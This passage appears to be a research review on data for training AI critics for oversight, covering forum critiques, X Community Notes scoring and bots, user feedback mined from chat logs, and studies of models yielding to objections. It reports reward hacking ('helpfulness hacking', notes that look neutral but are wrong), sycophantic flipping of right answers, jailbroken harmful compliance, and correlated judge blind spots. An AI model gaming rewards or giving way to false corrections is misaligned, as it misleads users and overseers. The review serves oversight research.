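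The model being trained reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them and chooses the better one. It gets credit for key points only when it chooses correctly, so a detailed argument for the wrong answer doesn't raise its reward. For the 48,000 examples without human critiques, the model that writes the lists of key points gets a higher reward when critiques that led to the right choice score higher on its lists than critiques that led to the wrong one.

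Li and colleagues report improvements on all seven benchmarks they tried. But they started from HelpSteer3's paid critiques and didn't test the method on forum critiques, many more of which would be wrong.

### Was thread data too noisy, or never tested fairly?

Researchers may have moved to other data because forum replies contain too many errors. Shepherd provides some evidence for this. Adding a small number of paid critiques improved the model even on Reddit questions, it gave more wrong verdicts than ChatGPT, and one of the examples chosen to illustrate its data was probably a false correction. McAleese and colleagues' result without planted bugs also suggests that critics learn poorly when nobody knows for certain what is wrong with the answer.

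This evidence is not conclusive. Shepherd's wrong verdicts could be due to its small size or to its fine-tuning by imitation. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to rank critiques of code, so the contractors' disagreements may be weak evidence about votes on AskHistorians. McAleese and colleagues didn't compare their own data with forum replies, and neither did Xi and colleagues or Li and colleagues.

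The other explanation is that forum data never got a fair test. Shepherd used only about 6,700 mined critiques, a tiny fraction of what Stack Exchange and Reddit contain. It selected them using phrase lists and vote counts, and a current language model could easily do better. For example, a model could read the dates in the Internet Explorer thread and work out that the answer had probably gone out of date. Language models have already made it much easier to match comments with edits on Stack Overflow.

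Another, simpler reason for the shift is that researchers had better options for the tasks they were working on. They could check code with tests and maths with answer keys. Both methods can provide as many examples as a developer's budget allows, and the mistakes come from language models instead of people. This is an advantage because the critic has to catch models' mistakes, which may differ a lot from those of people answering questions on Reddit.

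This seems the most likely explanation, and it makes the second reading more convincing than the first. Shepherd's filters were too noisy, but its results don't show that better filters would fail. They also don't show that forum data would be worth the effort.

Forum replies cover subjects that tests and answer keys can't, though a critic may not need training on every subject it reviews. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique rated only 6% that poorly. A critic trained mostly on planted bugs can therefore be useful outside code, although the two percentages aren't perfectly comparable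 because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group.

A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a current model on paid critiques alone and another on the same critiques plus well-filtered forum replies. The questions would come from fields such as cooking, history and medicine, and experts would check the answers and a sample of the forum replies. The most important result would be how often each version called a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If adding the filtered replies didn't reduce those errors, the case against using forum replies would be much stronger.

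## Community Notes: corrections rated by people who usually disagree

Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections to other people's posts. X shows a correction publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A note therefore has to satisfy readers in more than one political camp, whereas a reply can win a delta by persuading one person. Notes also have to cite a source, which makes them better examples for a critic to imitate than the forum replies used to train Shepherd, none of which contained links.

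### How a note gets published

To join Community Notes, a user needs an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) explains that new members can only rate other people's notes, and may write their own once their ratings prove reliable.

If the rice post appeared on X, a Community Notes member could propose a note saying that reheating leaves the toxin behind, with a link to a food safety agency. At first only other members would see the note, and its status would be "needs more ratings". They would rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and could tick reasons such as "good sources" or "missing key points". If enough members who usually disagree rated it helpful, its status would change to "helpful" and everyone would see it under the post.

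From 2021 to early 2025, only 8.3% of notes reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The dataset is still large because X publishes every note and rating. By December 2025 it held over 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings.

### How the scoring works

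In an early version, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded raters could publish whatever they agreed with. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement they developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not helpful, from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the global mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general. i_u measures how lenient this rater is, and i_n measures how helpful this note is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

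The program estimates the factors from who has agreed with whom, without any data entered about people's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the result lines up closely with left (negative) and right (positive).

The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings while penalizing large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater or note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. So when viewpoint could explain a note's good ratings, the program mostly attributes them to viewpoint and leaves the note term low.

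In this invented example, the global mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (rater terms of 0), and the viewpoint factors are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| Note | Left raters who said "helpful" | Right raters who said "helpful" | Share helpful | Viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | Nobody rated it | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.29 |
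| C | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | −0.10 | 0.49 |

A simple vote would rank A first and C last, but the note terms put them in the opposite order. For B, the average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The midpoint is 0.5, which is 0.3 above the global mean, and the penalty trims this to 0.29. It makes no difference that the left cast four times as many votes. For C, the midpoint of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.7, which gives a note term of about 0.5. A has no ratings from the right, so the data can't separate a good note from a partisan one. Its ratings are 0.8 above the mean, and because the penalty on the note term is five times higher, the program assigns only a sixth of that to the note term. (The real program estimates the raters' values at the same time.)

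Wojcik and colleagues gave helpful status to notes that scored 0.40 or above, so only note C would appear on X. Truong and colleagues add that a note's viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

The program then runs a second time without the less reliable raters. In the 2022 version, at least 66% of a rater's early ratings had to match the status each note got in the first run. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. The tests remove careless people, but also anyone who is often right when the consensus is wrong.

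### What a high score means

A high note term means raters with different viewpoints found the note more helpful than their leniency and politics would predict. "Helpful" covers tone, clarity and relevance as well as accuracy.

Agreement across camps also protects only against errors that divide the camps. For example, if most people on both the left and the right wrongly believe that reheating leftover rice makes it safe, a note saying so could win support from both sides and get a high score.

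Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. People who saw a note the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers call such notes "objectively informative", but the test measured persuasion, so a convincing false note would also have passed.

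*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That would be far better precision than any forum filter is likely to achieve, though there are plenty of authoritative sources to cite on vaccines.

A low score is much weaker evidence that a note is bad. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and bots proposed notes, but none were approved. Ratings depend on how hard a claim is to check as well as on politics. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that raters were more likely to mark notes on harder-to-check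 claims as missing key points, but no more likely to mark them as incorrect.

Truong and colleagues estimated how many good notes the system misses by running X's own code on simulated raters whose true opinions they knew. Even when every rater was honest, the system failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The formula works well when notes get enough ratings, but most real notes don't get enough.

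Anyone training a critic should therefore treat unpublished notes as unlabelled, not as bad critiques. The notes that raters actively rejected are more useful. Raters can tick "note not needed", which marks a post that a critic should probably leave alone. Forum data has almost no examples of this kind.

### Using the score as a reward

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which trains models to write notes by using the note term as a reward. A reward model would learn to predict how various kinds of raters would respond to a note. Combining those predictions would give an expected note term, which would be the reward.

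This is a better reward than a delta, because a model couldn't earn it by telling one camp what it wants to hear. But Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The training could also produce bland notes that avoid offending anyone. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach, which might help but wouldn't make the notes more accurate.

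No published paper appears to describe a training run under that name. The closest thing is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model described in a September 2026 paper by Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. They gave it extra training on Community Notes data, including "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They don't disclose the reward, so it is unclear whether they used the note term or something simpler, such as whether a note reached helpful status. They also describe their comparisons between writing techniques as limited, and it isn't possible to tell how much the extra training helped.

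Other developers may not be allowed to try it. Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

### A field trial of machine-written notes

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers' bots propose notes, but people still did all the rating. Li and Bakker ran one of these bots from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

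Human notes reached helpful status more often than the bot's (18.0% compared with 13.1%), but they had an advantage in timing. The bot could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for the bot's, and the scoring formula penalizes notes with few ratings.

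Li and Bakker dealt with this in three ways. Their main analysis compared individual ratings instead of final statuses. The average note got these shares of "helpful" ratings from each group:

| Raters | Bot's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The bot's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Third, they compared notes written at about the same time. When the bot's note and the human note were written no more than an hour apart, 21.6% of the bot's notes and 22.8% of the human notes reached helpful status, a difference too small to show which did better.

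The bot's advantage looks smaller in direct comparisons than in the table. People who rated both notes on a post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, and preferred the bot's note in 54% of the remaining cases. In another comparison, which used X's own scores and counted every post equally, the bot's note scored higher 46% of the time. The bot's notes were probably about as good as the human ones, and perhaps slightly better, which is still impressive for a small model that is now more than a year old.

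The reasons raters ticked are more informative for training a critic. Raters were more likely to credit the bot's notes than human-written ones with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But among raters who objected to a note, 24% marked the bot's notes as incorrect and 23% marked the human ones, so there is no sign that the bot was more accurate. The bot's notes were also more likely to be marked "note not needed" (37% against 26%), often because the bot had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

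### X's own bot

Most machine-written notes now come from X itself. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's bot, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. They also found that among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written note and 30% had no machine-written one.

The bot achieves this mainly by being selective. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. CN Grok and the standard Grok 4.20 then draft notes, and several other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After publication, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. These early deletions explain much of the reduction in ratings. In June the bot produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of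 which about 3,600 reached helpful status.

The bot's success rate is about 9%. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, calculates a similar rate and says it is in line with those of other leading bots and below those of some of the most prolific human writers. The bot's lead comes largely from its volume and speed.

X's rules also reward every bot for pleasing the raters, even if its developer never trains it on their feedback. A bot's daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated not helpful, divided by its total notes. A bot with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to avoid subjects where accurate notes rarely win agreement, such as disputed elections.

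### People correcting machine drafts

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and people suggest improvements. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman of Community Notes describing it as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". This feedback may be the most relevant data on X for oversight research, because people are criticising a model's output instead of another person's post.

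When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Members then rate the draft and can explain what is wrong with it. The system may replace the draft with a new version, and is more likely to do so if raters have found it unhelpful. Each new version counts as a new note and needs its own ratings.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The notes spanned 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and received 211,850 pieces of feedback, mostly ratings. The researchers had GPT-5.5 sort 10,458 written suggestions by type, then used Grok to judge whether the next version had adopted them.

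| Type of suggestion | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Challenges a claim | 40.1% |
| Says whether the post needs a note | 21.4% |
| Adds context | 15.7% |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% |
| Expresses a moral or personal judgment | 6.7% |
| Objects to the use of AI | 4.8% |
| Edits the wording or format | 4.1% |

Nearly half of the suggestions (48.8%) were unverifiable because they contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits, but only 1.2% of the moral and personal judgments, which were the least useful types.

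The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first. De and colleagues examined which kinds of suggestion went with larger gains, after adjusting for the note's earlier score and the number of suggestions. Challenges to the main claim were associated with a gain of 0.085, which is substantial when the threshold for helpful status is 0.40. Edits to the wording and comments on whether the post needed a note had similar effects. Added context, criticisms of sources, and the verifiability of a suggestion had no clear effect.

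These results come from only 285 revisions, because few had both an adopted suggestion and enough ratings to score the versions before and after. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so some of the gains may reflect a change in raters. A higher score after an unverifiable suggestion also doesn't show that the suggestion was right.

Even so, each of these revisions includes a model's answer, a person's criticism, the revised answer and a score for each version. Critique-RL needed problems with known answers to tell whether a critique had helped. Here the ratings are a rough substitute for known answers on subjects that have none, although 285 examples are far too few to train on.

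### Why so few collaborative notes succeed

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. (Human notes did better than the bot's in Li and Bakker's trial, but that trial covered only posts that many users had already flagged.)

De and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human ones. Miller and colleagues say a note generally needs at least 10 ratings to reach helpful status, so more than half of collaborative notes had almost no chance of reaching it, however good they were.

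Revising a note makes this worse because the new version starts with no ratings. By the fifth version, only 21.7% of the original raters were still taking part. Collaborative notes also take longer to receive a verdict. De and colleagues speculate that some members don't want to work on AI drafts, and that others are put off by being expected to write suggestions. The researchers recommend carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

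The posts may also differ. Of those with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other notes, perhaps because they were harder to check or fewer people saw them. De and colleagues didn't measure difficulty, so the 1.8% isn't good evidence that people make machine drafts worse.

### Manipulation and the active minority

Because many notes have few ratings, a small group can change the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The person who wrote the post that the note was attached to then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day it had lost that status. The timing suggests that the subscribers caused the change, but doesn't prove it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty other cases where this Telegram channel or another urged subscribers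 to rate notes.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes. The attackers didn't need to coordinate. The system filters out raters who disagree with the consensus, but above about 12%, the attackers shifted the consensus enough to avoid removal. Coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes from one side. Recruiting 12% of all raters would be difficult on the real system, but two or three people would be enough to reach that share on a note with ten or twenty ratings.

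Honest raters can also have too much influence. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were considerably more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's code without some of the most active raters, different notes reached the public. They conclude that the outcome often depends on a few dozen users. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings, and points out that this small group disproportionately affects the viewpoint scale.

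"Agreement across camps" may therefore mean agreement between a few committed people from each camp. These raters may be well informed, and De and colleagues found that suggestions from high-volume raters were associated with larger improvements, while those from ideologically extreme raters were associated with smaller ones. Before using a note as training data, it would make sense to check how many people rated it and whether its status would change without the most active raters.

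### When machines write most of the notes

DiResta reports that by September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote over 90% of the notes from bots and 55% of all notes that reached helpful status. A critic trained on recent helpful notes would therefore learn largely from Grok. It would pick up Grok's style and choice of subjects, and probably also any of Grok's errors that raters miss. If X trains the next version of CN Grok on those ratings, the same errors could become more common.

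People may also be contributing less. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared participation after X introduced Grok with a projection of the earlier trend. The numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Many users now ask Grok whether a post is true. Human note writers use it too, and in Li and Bakker's data 2.6% of human notes cited a Grok answer as a source.

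X's bot also deletes its worst notes before many people have rated them. This saves raters' time but leaves less evidence about why those notes failed, and a critic would need that evidence to avoid the same mistakes.

One advantage of machine-written notes as training data is that they show how people judge a model's critiques. X labels notes from bots, so researchers can separate them from human ones. Readers on ChangeMyView couldn't do this when researchers posted machine-written comments there without saying so. Anyone who wants only human critiques can use notes from before September 2025, when the first bot joined, although some of those writers may have had help from a chatbot.

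## Users correcting chatbots: feedback mined from chat logs

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user can point it out in the next message. These corrections are the closest thing to oversight in organic data, because they address a model's text rather than another person's. The chatbot usually responds to the objection, so a log often contains an answer, a criticism and a revised answer, in that order.

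In a chat, unlike a discussion thread, no other readers vote on the objection, so anyone mining the log has only the user's word that the chatbot was wrong. The user may also be a poor judge of the answer, since they may have asked the question because they didn't know it.

Most research uses two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations, many from people comparing models. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and more of them were doing everyday tasks.

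### What users say when an answer is wrong

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts feedback into five categories. One author read the first 300 LMSYS conversations in which the user had replied at least once. After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained, of which 77 contained 101 cases of feedback in total. In the invented examples below, a user has asked a chatbot about rice left out overnight.

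| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I meant rice that's already cooked." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, reheating doesn't destroy the toxin." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure? Even after a whole night?" | 24 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

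Only the 18 cases in the second row are clearly critiques. "That's wrong" doesn't identify the error, and someone who asks for clarification may just want more detail.

### From 101 cases to 170,000

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then prompted Mixtral, an open language model, to find feedback. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, Mixtral flagged 134 cases, of which 58 were real, a precision of 43%. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, it labelled "Can I make you on my own computer?" a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new question.

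Running the same prompt on all one million LMSYS conversations produced 173,859 examples. If the precision was the same throughout, only about 75,000 were real feedback. Newer models should do better, but the task is still hard. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini was right 55% of the time when it labeled every user message in a conversation as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

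Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 examples of answers that users had liked. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of the original models 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time. But the original models had not been trained to chat, so almost any reasonable conversations would have helped. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred the fine-tuned version of the largest model to the original 78% of the time, and a version trained on random chats 75% of the time. Adding criticised answers as examples of what to avoid raised the 78% to 79%.

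The feedback therefore contributed only a few points. This training also ignored what the users' criticisms said, treating each as a thumbs down.

An earlier system made more use of the content of users' feedback. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained a "reply corrector" to turn a chatbot's bad reply and the user's criticism of it into a better reply. They then trained the chatbot on the corrected replies. People rated 41.9% of its responses good, up from 33.2%, and 45.5% when the training also penalised bad replies. The researchers filtered out criticisms such as "You are talking nonsense!" because they contained no information the corrector could use.

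One study assumed that users mean well and explain every bad reply. That was true in its data, because crowdworkers had to write an explanation. A classifier that judged whether a reply was good was right about 75% of the time when it saw only the conversation so far, and about 96% when it also saw the user's next message. On chats with a public chatbot, where users could write whatever they liked, seeing the next message raised its accuracy only from 57% to 60%. The classifier did worse there partly because it hadn't trained on those chats, but ordinary users probably also say much less about what went wrong.

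### The case against using the feedback

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of real criticism improves a model. They took prompts whose original answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one from scratch and one after reading the original answer and the user's feedback. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers separately.

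They scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder. The two benchmarks use different scales, and higher is better on both.

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
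| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna scored slightly lower on WildBench than before any fine-tuning (26.0).

The researchers suggest that targeted fixes may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Another possible reason is that WildBench's questions are more precise. Feedback often reveals something the user wanted but hadn't said, so training on it may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe, then say it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the first message with a vegan recipe would make it less helpful to most people who want pasta.

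Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. On the LMSYS prompts, it rated the answer written with feedback higher only 48% of the time when its input included the feedback, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

Users sometimes praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request after their prompts had bypassed its safety training. Training a model to repeat answers that received positive feedback would reinforce that behaviour.

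Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta got better results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They had a small Llama model rewrite its answers to WildChat prompts using the users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. A model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original ChatGPT ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% after similar training on rewrites from scratch. However, the results depended on using reward models to filter out bad rewrites. Filtering raised the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on their test with real users' requests, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks.

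### Fixes the judge didn't recognise

In September, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback works and the scoring is at fault. They used 1,000 cases of real feedback from public chat logs and 2,000 artificial cases. For each artificial case, they had a model plant an error in a good answer and write a user's complaint about it, so the complaint was meant to be right every time.

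Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each flawed answer with and without the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

The most informative cases are those where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, because the judge should then always choose it.

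| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback: fixed without it | 70% | 26% |
| Real feedback: fixed with it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the only revision that fixed the problem | 34% of 215 | 54% of 274 |
| Planted errors: fixed without feedback | 86% | 49% |
| Planted errors: fixed with feedback | 96% | 81% |
| Judge chose the only revision that fixed the problem | 55% of 205 | 81% of 574 |

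With real feedback and the larger model, the judge preferred the unfixed revision 63% of the time, which is worse than chance. If this is typical, Liu and colleagues' comparisons may have undervalued feedback for the same reason. It is less clear whether this explains their WildBench results, where the judge was scoring answers to new questions.

Part of the problem seems to be that the judge rewarded polish. The models changed tone and formatting more when they revised without feedback, and content more when they had it. The researchers tried to control for this by taking answers that had been polished but not fixed and revising them again, with or without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback fixed the answer, the judge chose it just 34% of the time.

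They also found signs of shared blind spots. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly on 88% of the errors it could fix unaided and 72% of those it could fix only with feedback. This may be why the default judge did well on the smaller model's revisions, since a strong model can often easily spot errors that a weak one fails on. In an early test with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge was right 95% of the time.

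Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that users supply information the models don't have. That may be true of some real feedback, but it doesn't explain the judge's failures on planted errors. When the judge compared an original answer with the same answer plus a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Since it could recognise those errors when nothing else differed, its failures probably have more to do with overlooking the errors than with lacking the knowledge to detect them.

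### Was the user right?

In the real cases, a revision counted as "fixed" if Gemini judged that it did what the user asked. Human annotators checked 63 of these verdicts, and their agreement with Gemini was 0.24, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. This measure can be low when most cases get the same label, so the raw agreement may have been better than 0.24 suggests. Even so, some of the 215 "fixed" revisions probably weren't fixed, so the judge may have been right to prefer the other one in those cases. The 55% for planted errors is more reliable than the 34% for real cases, but it is still poor.

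A revision could also count as fixed because the model adopted a user's false correction, as models sometimes do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) suggests that users often object for reasons other than accuracy. Huang examined WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with it. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the chatbot disagreed and 8.2% when it agreed.

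Whether the chatbot was right affected pushback less than whether it disagreed with the user. When it disagreed, users pushed back 24% of the time if a language model judged the chatbot wrong and 19% if it judged the chatbot right. When it agreed, the figures were 12% and 7%. A different model's labels for a small subset of the disagreements gave a wider gap, 27% against 14%. With either set of labels, users were at most about twice as likely to push back when the chatbot was wrong to disagree as when it was right to, far below the factor of 21 that the filter in the earlier example needed to reach 90% precision.

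Huang's results come from conversations about positions people already held, and a user whose program has just crashed is probably a more reliable judge of whether the chatbot was wrong. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a user's "that's wrong" as a label. They are also a reason to be cautious about replacing real users with simulated ones. The main simulator Huang tested, based on a GPT model, objected mostly when the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected the claim that its simulated user was supposed to believe.

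Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. Before choosing their 1,000 real cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed. A human annotator checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

A single message can also mix both kinds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each message into parts. It labels a part "Fix" if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, "Spec" if it is an optional preference, and "Null" if it gives no reliable guidance. A factual correction would be a Fix, a request for a kitchen analogy a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem a Null. A critic should learn only from the Fix parts. However, the model being trained also does the labeling, so it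 may mislabel a correction that depends on something it hasn't learned.

### When the judge misses what the user caught

The most valuable feedback for oversight concerns errors that models miss. Users can find these because they know what they wanted, have run the code, or work in the field. But if a developer filters feedback with an LLM judge, the judge may discard these cases in particular. For the larger model, keeping only the revisions the judge preferred would have discarded 142 of the 215. Jin and colleagues' filter compared rewrites with the original answers, which is an easier test, so it may have lost fewer. They also used a model to score most of their results, and it could have missed the same fixes as the filter.

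A critic trained on the remaining feedback could score very well with a similar judge and still miss the errors users had caught. Adding more judges may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of automated judge tended to make the same mistakes, even when the researchers switched to more advanced versions. So when several judges agree that a user is wrong, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

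Showing the judge the user's objection would help it look in the right place. But as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge would have to check the objection, for example by running the code or finding a source.

Some objections will need a human expert, whose time is well spent on cases where the user and the judge disagree. If a user says an answer is wrong and the judge prefers it to the corrected version, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. The expert's verdict would identify either an error the judge can't detect or a false correction that a critic should learn not to make. Expert review would be slow and expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare pairs of revisions, but gave up on doing it at scale because the answers were so long and the subjects so varied.

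## Teaching models to concede when wrong and hold firm when right

When a user objects to an answer, a model can yield or hold, and its first answer may have been right or wrong. This gives four outcomes:

| | Model yields | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer was right** | Spoils a good answer | Keeps a good answer |
| **First answer was wrong** | Fixes the error, if the objection is right | Keeps the error |

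In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user objects to every answer, and the model flips its answer whenever it concedes. It concedes on 90% of its wrong answers, which corrects 18 of the 20. It also concedes on 30% of its right answers, which makes 24 of the 80 wrong. It ends up with 74% right, so it would have done better to ignore the user. If it conceded on only 10% of its right answers, it would lose 8 of them and finish with 90% right.

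The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of its right answers it can give up without becoming less accurate overall. With those same rates of 90% and 10%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy would fall to 90%. To break even, it could give up no more than about 5% of its right answers.

Real users object more selectively, which helps. In Huang's study of chat logs, users were at most about twice as likely to push back when the chatbot was wrong. If the user in the example objected to all 20 errors but only half of the right answers, even the model that yields on 30% of its right answers would improve to 86% accuracy.

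### How easily models give way

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested what happens when a user expresses doubt without giving an argument. Ten models answered questions from seven tasks, and a simulated user replied with one of five challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The researchers call this the FlipFlop effect.

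When challenged, every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the models had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell 6 points because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Across the models, accuracy fell by an average of 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and 23 points when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?"

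In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) selected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then showed one model's answer to the other as a user's objection. When the challenged model was wrong, they always chose an objection with the right answer, so yielding always switched the answer between right and wrong, as in the example. The table shows the averages for eight models. The last column applies those rates to a model that starts at 80% accuracy and faces an objection to every answer.

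| How the model saw the other answer | Yielded when right | Yielded when wrong | Final accuracy, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 38% |
| Full reasoning, formally worded | 45.2% | 66.4% | 57% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 59% |
| Both answers side by side, with no user | 31.1% | 55.7% | 66% |
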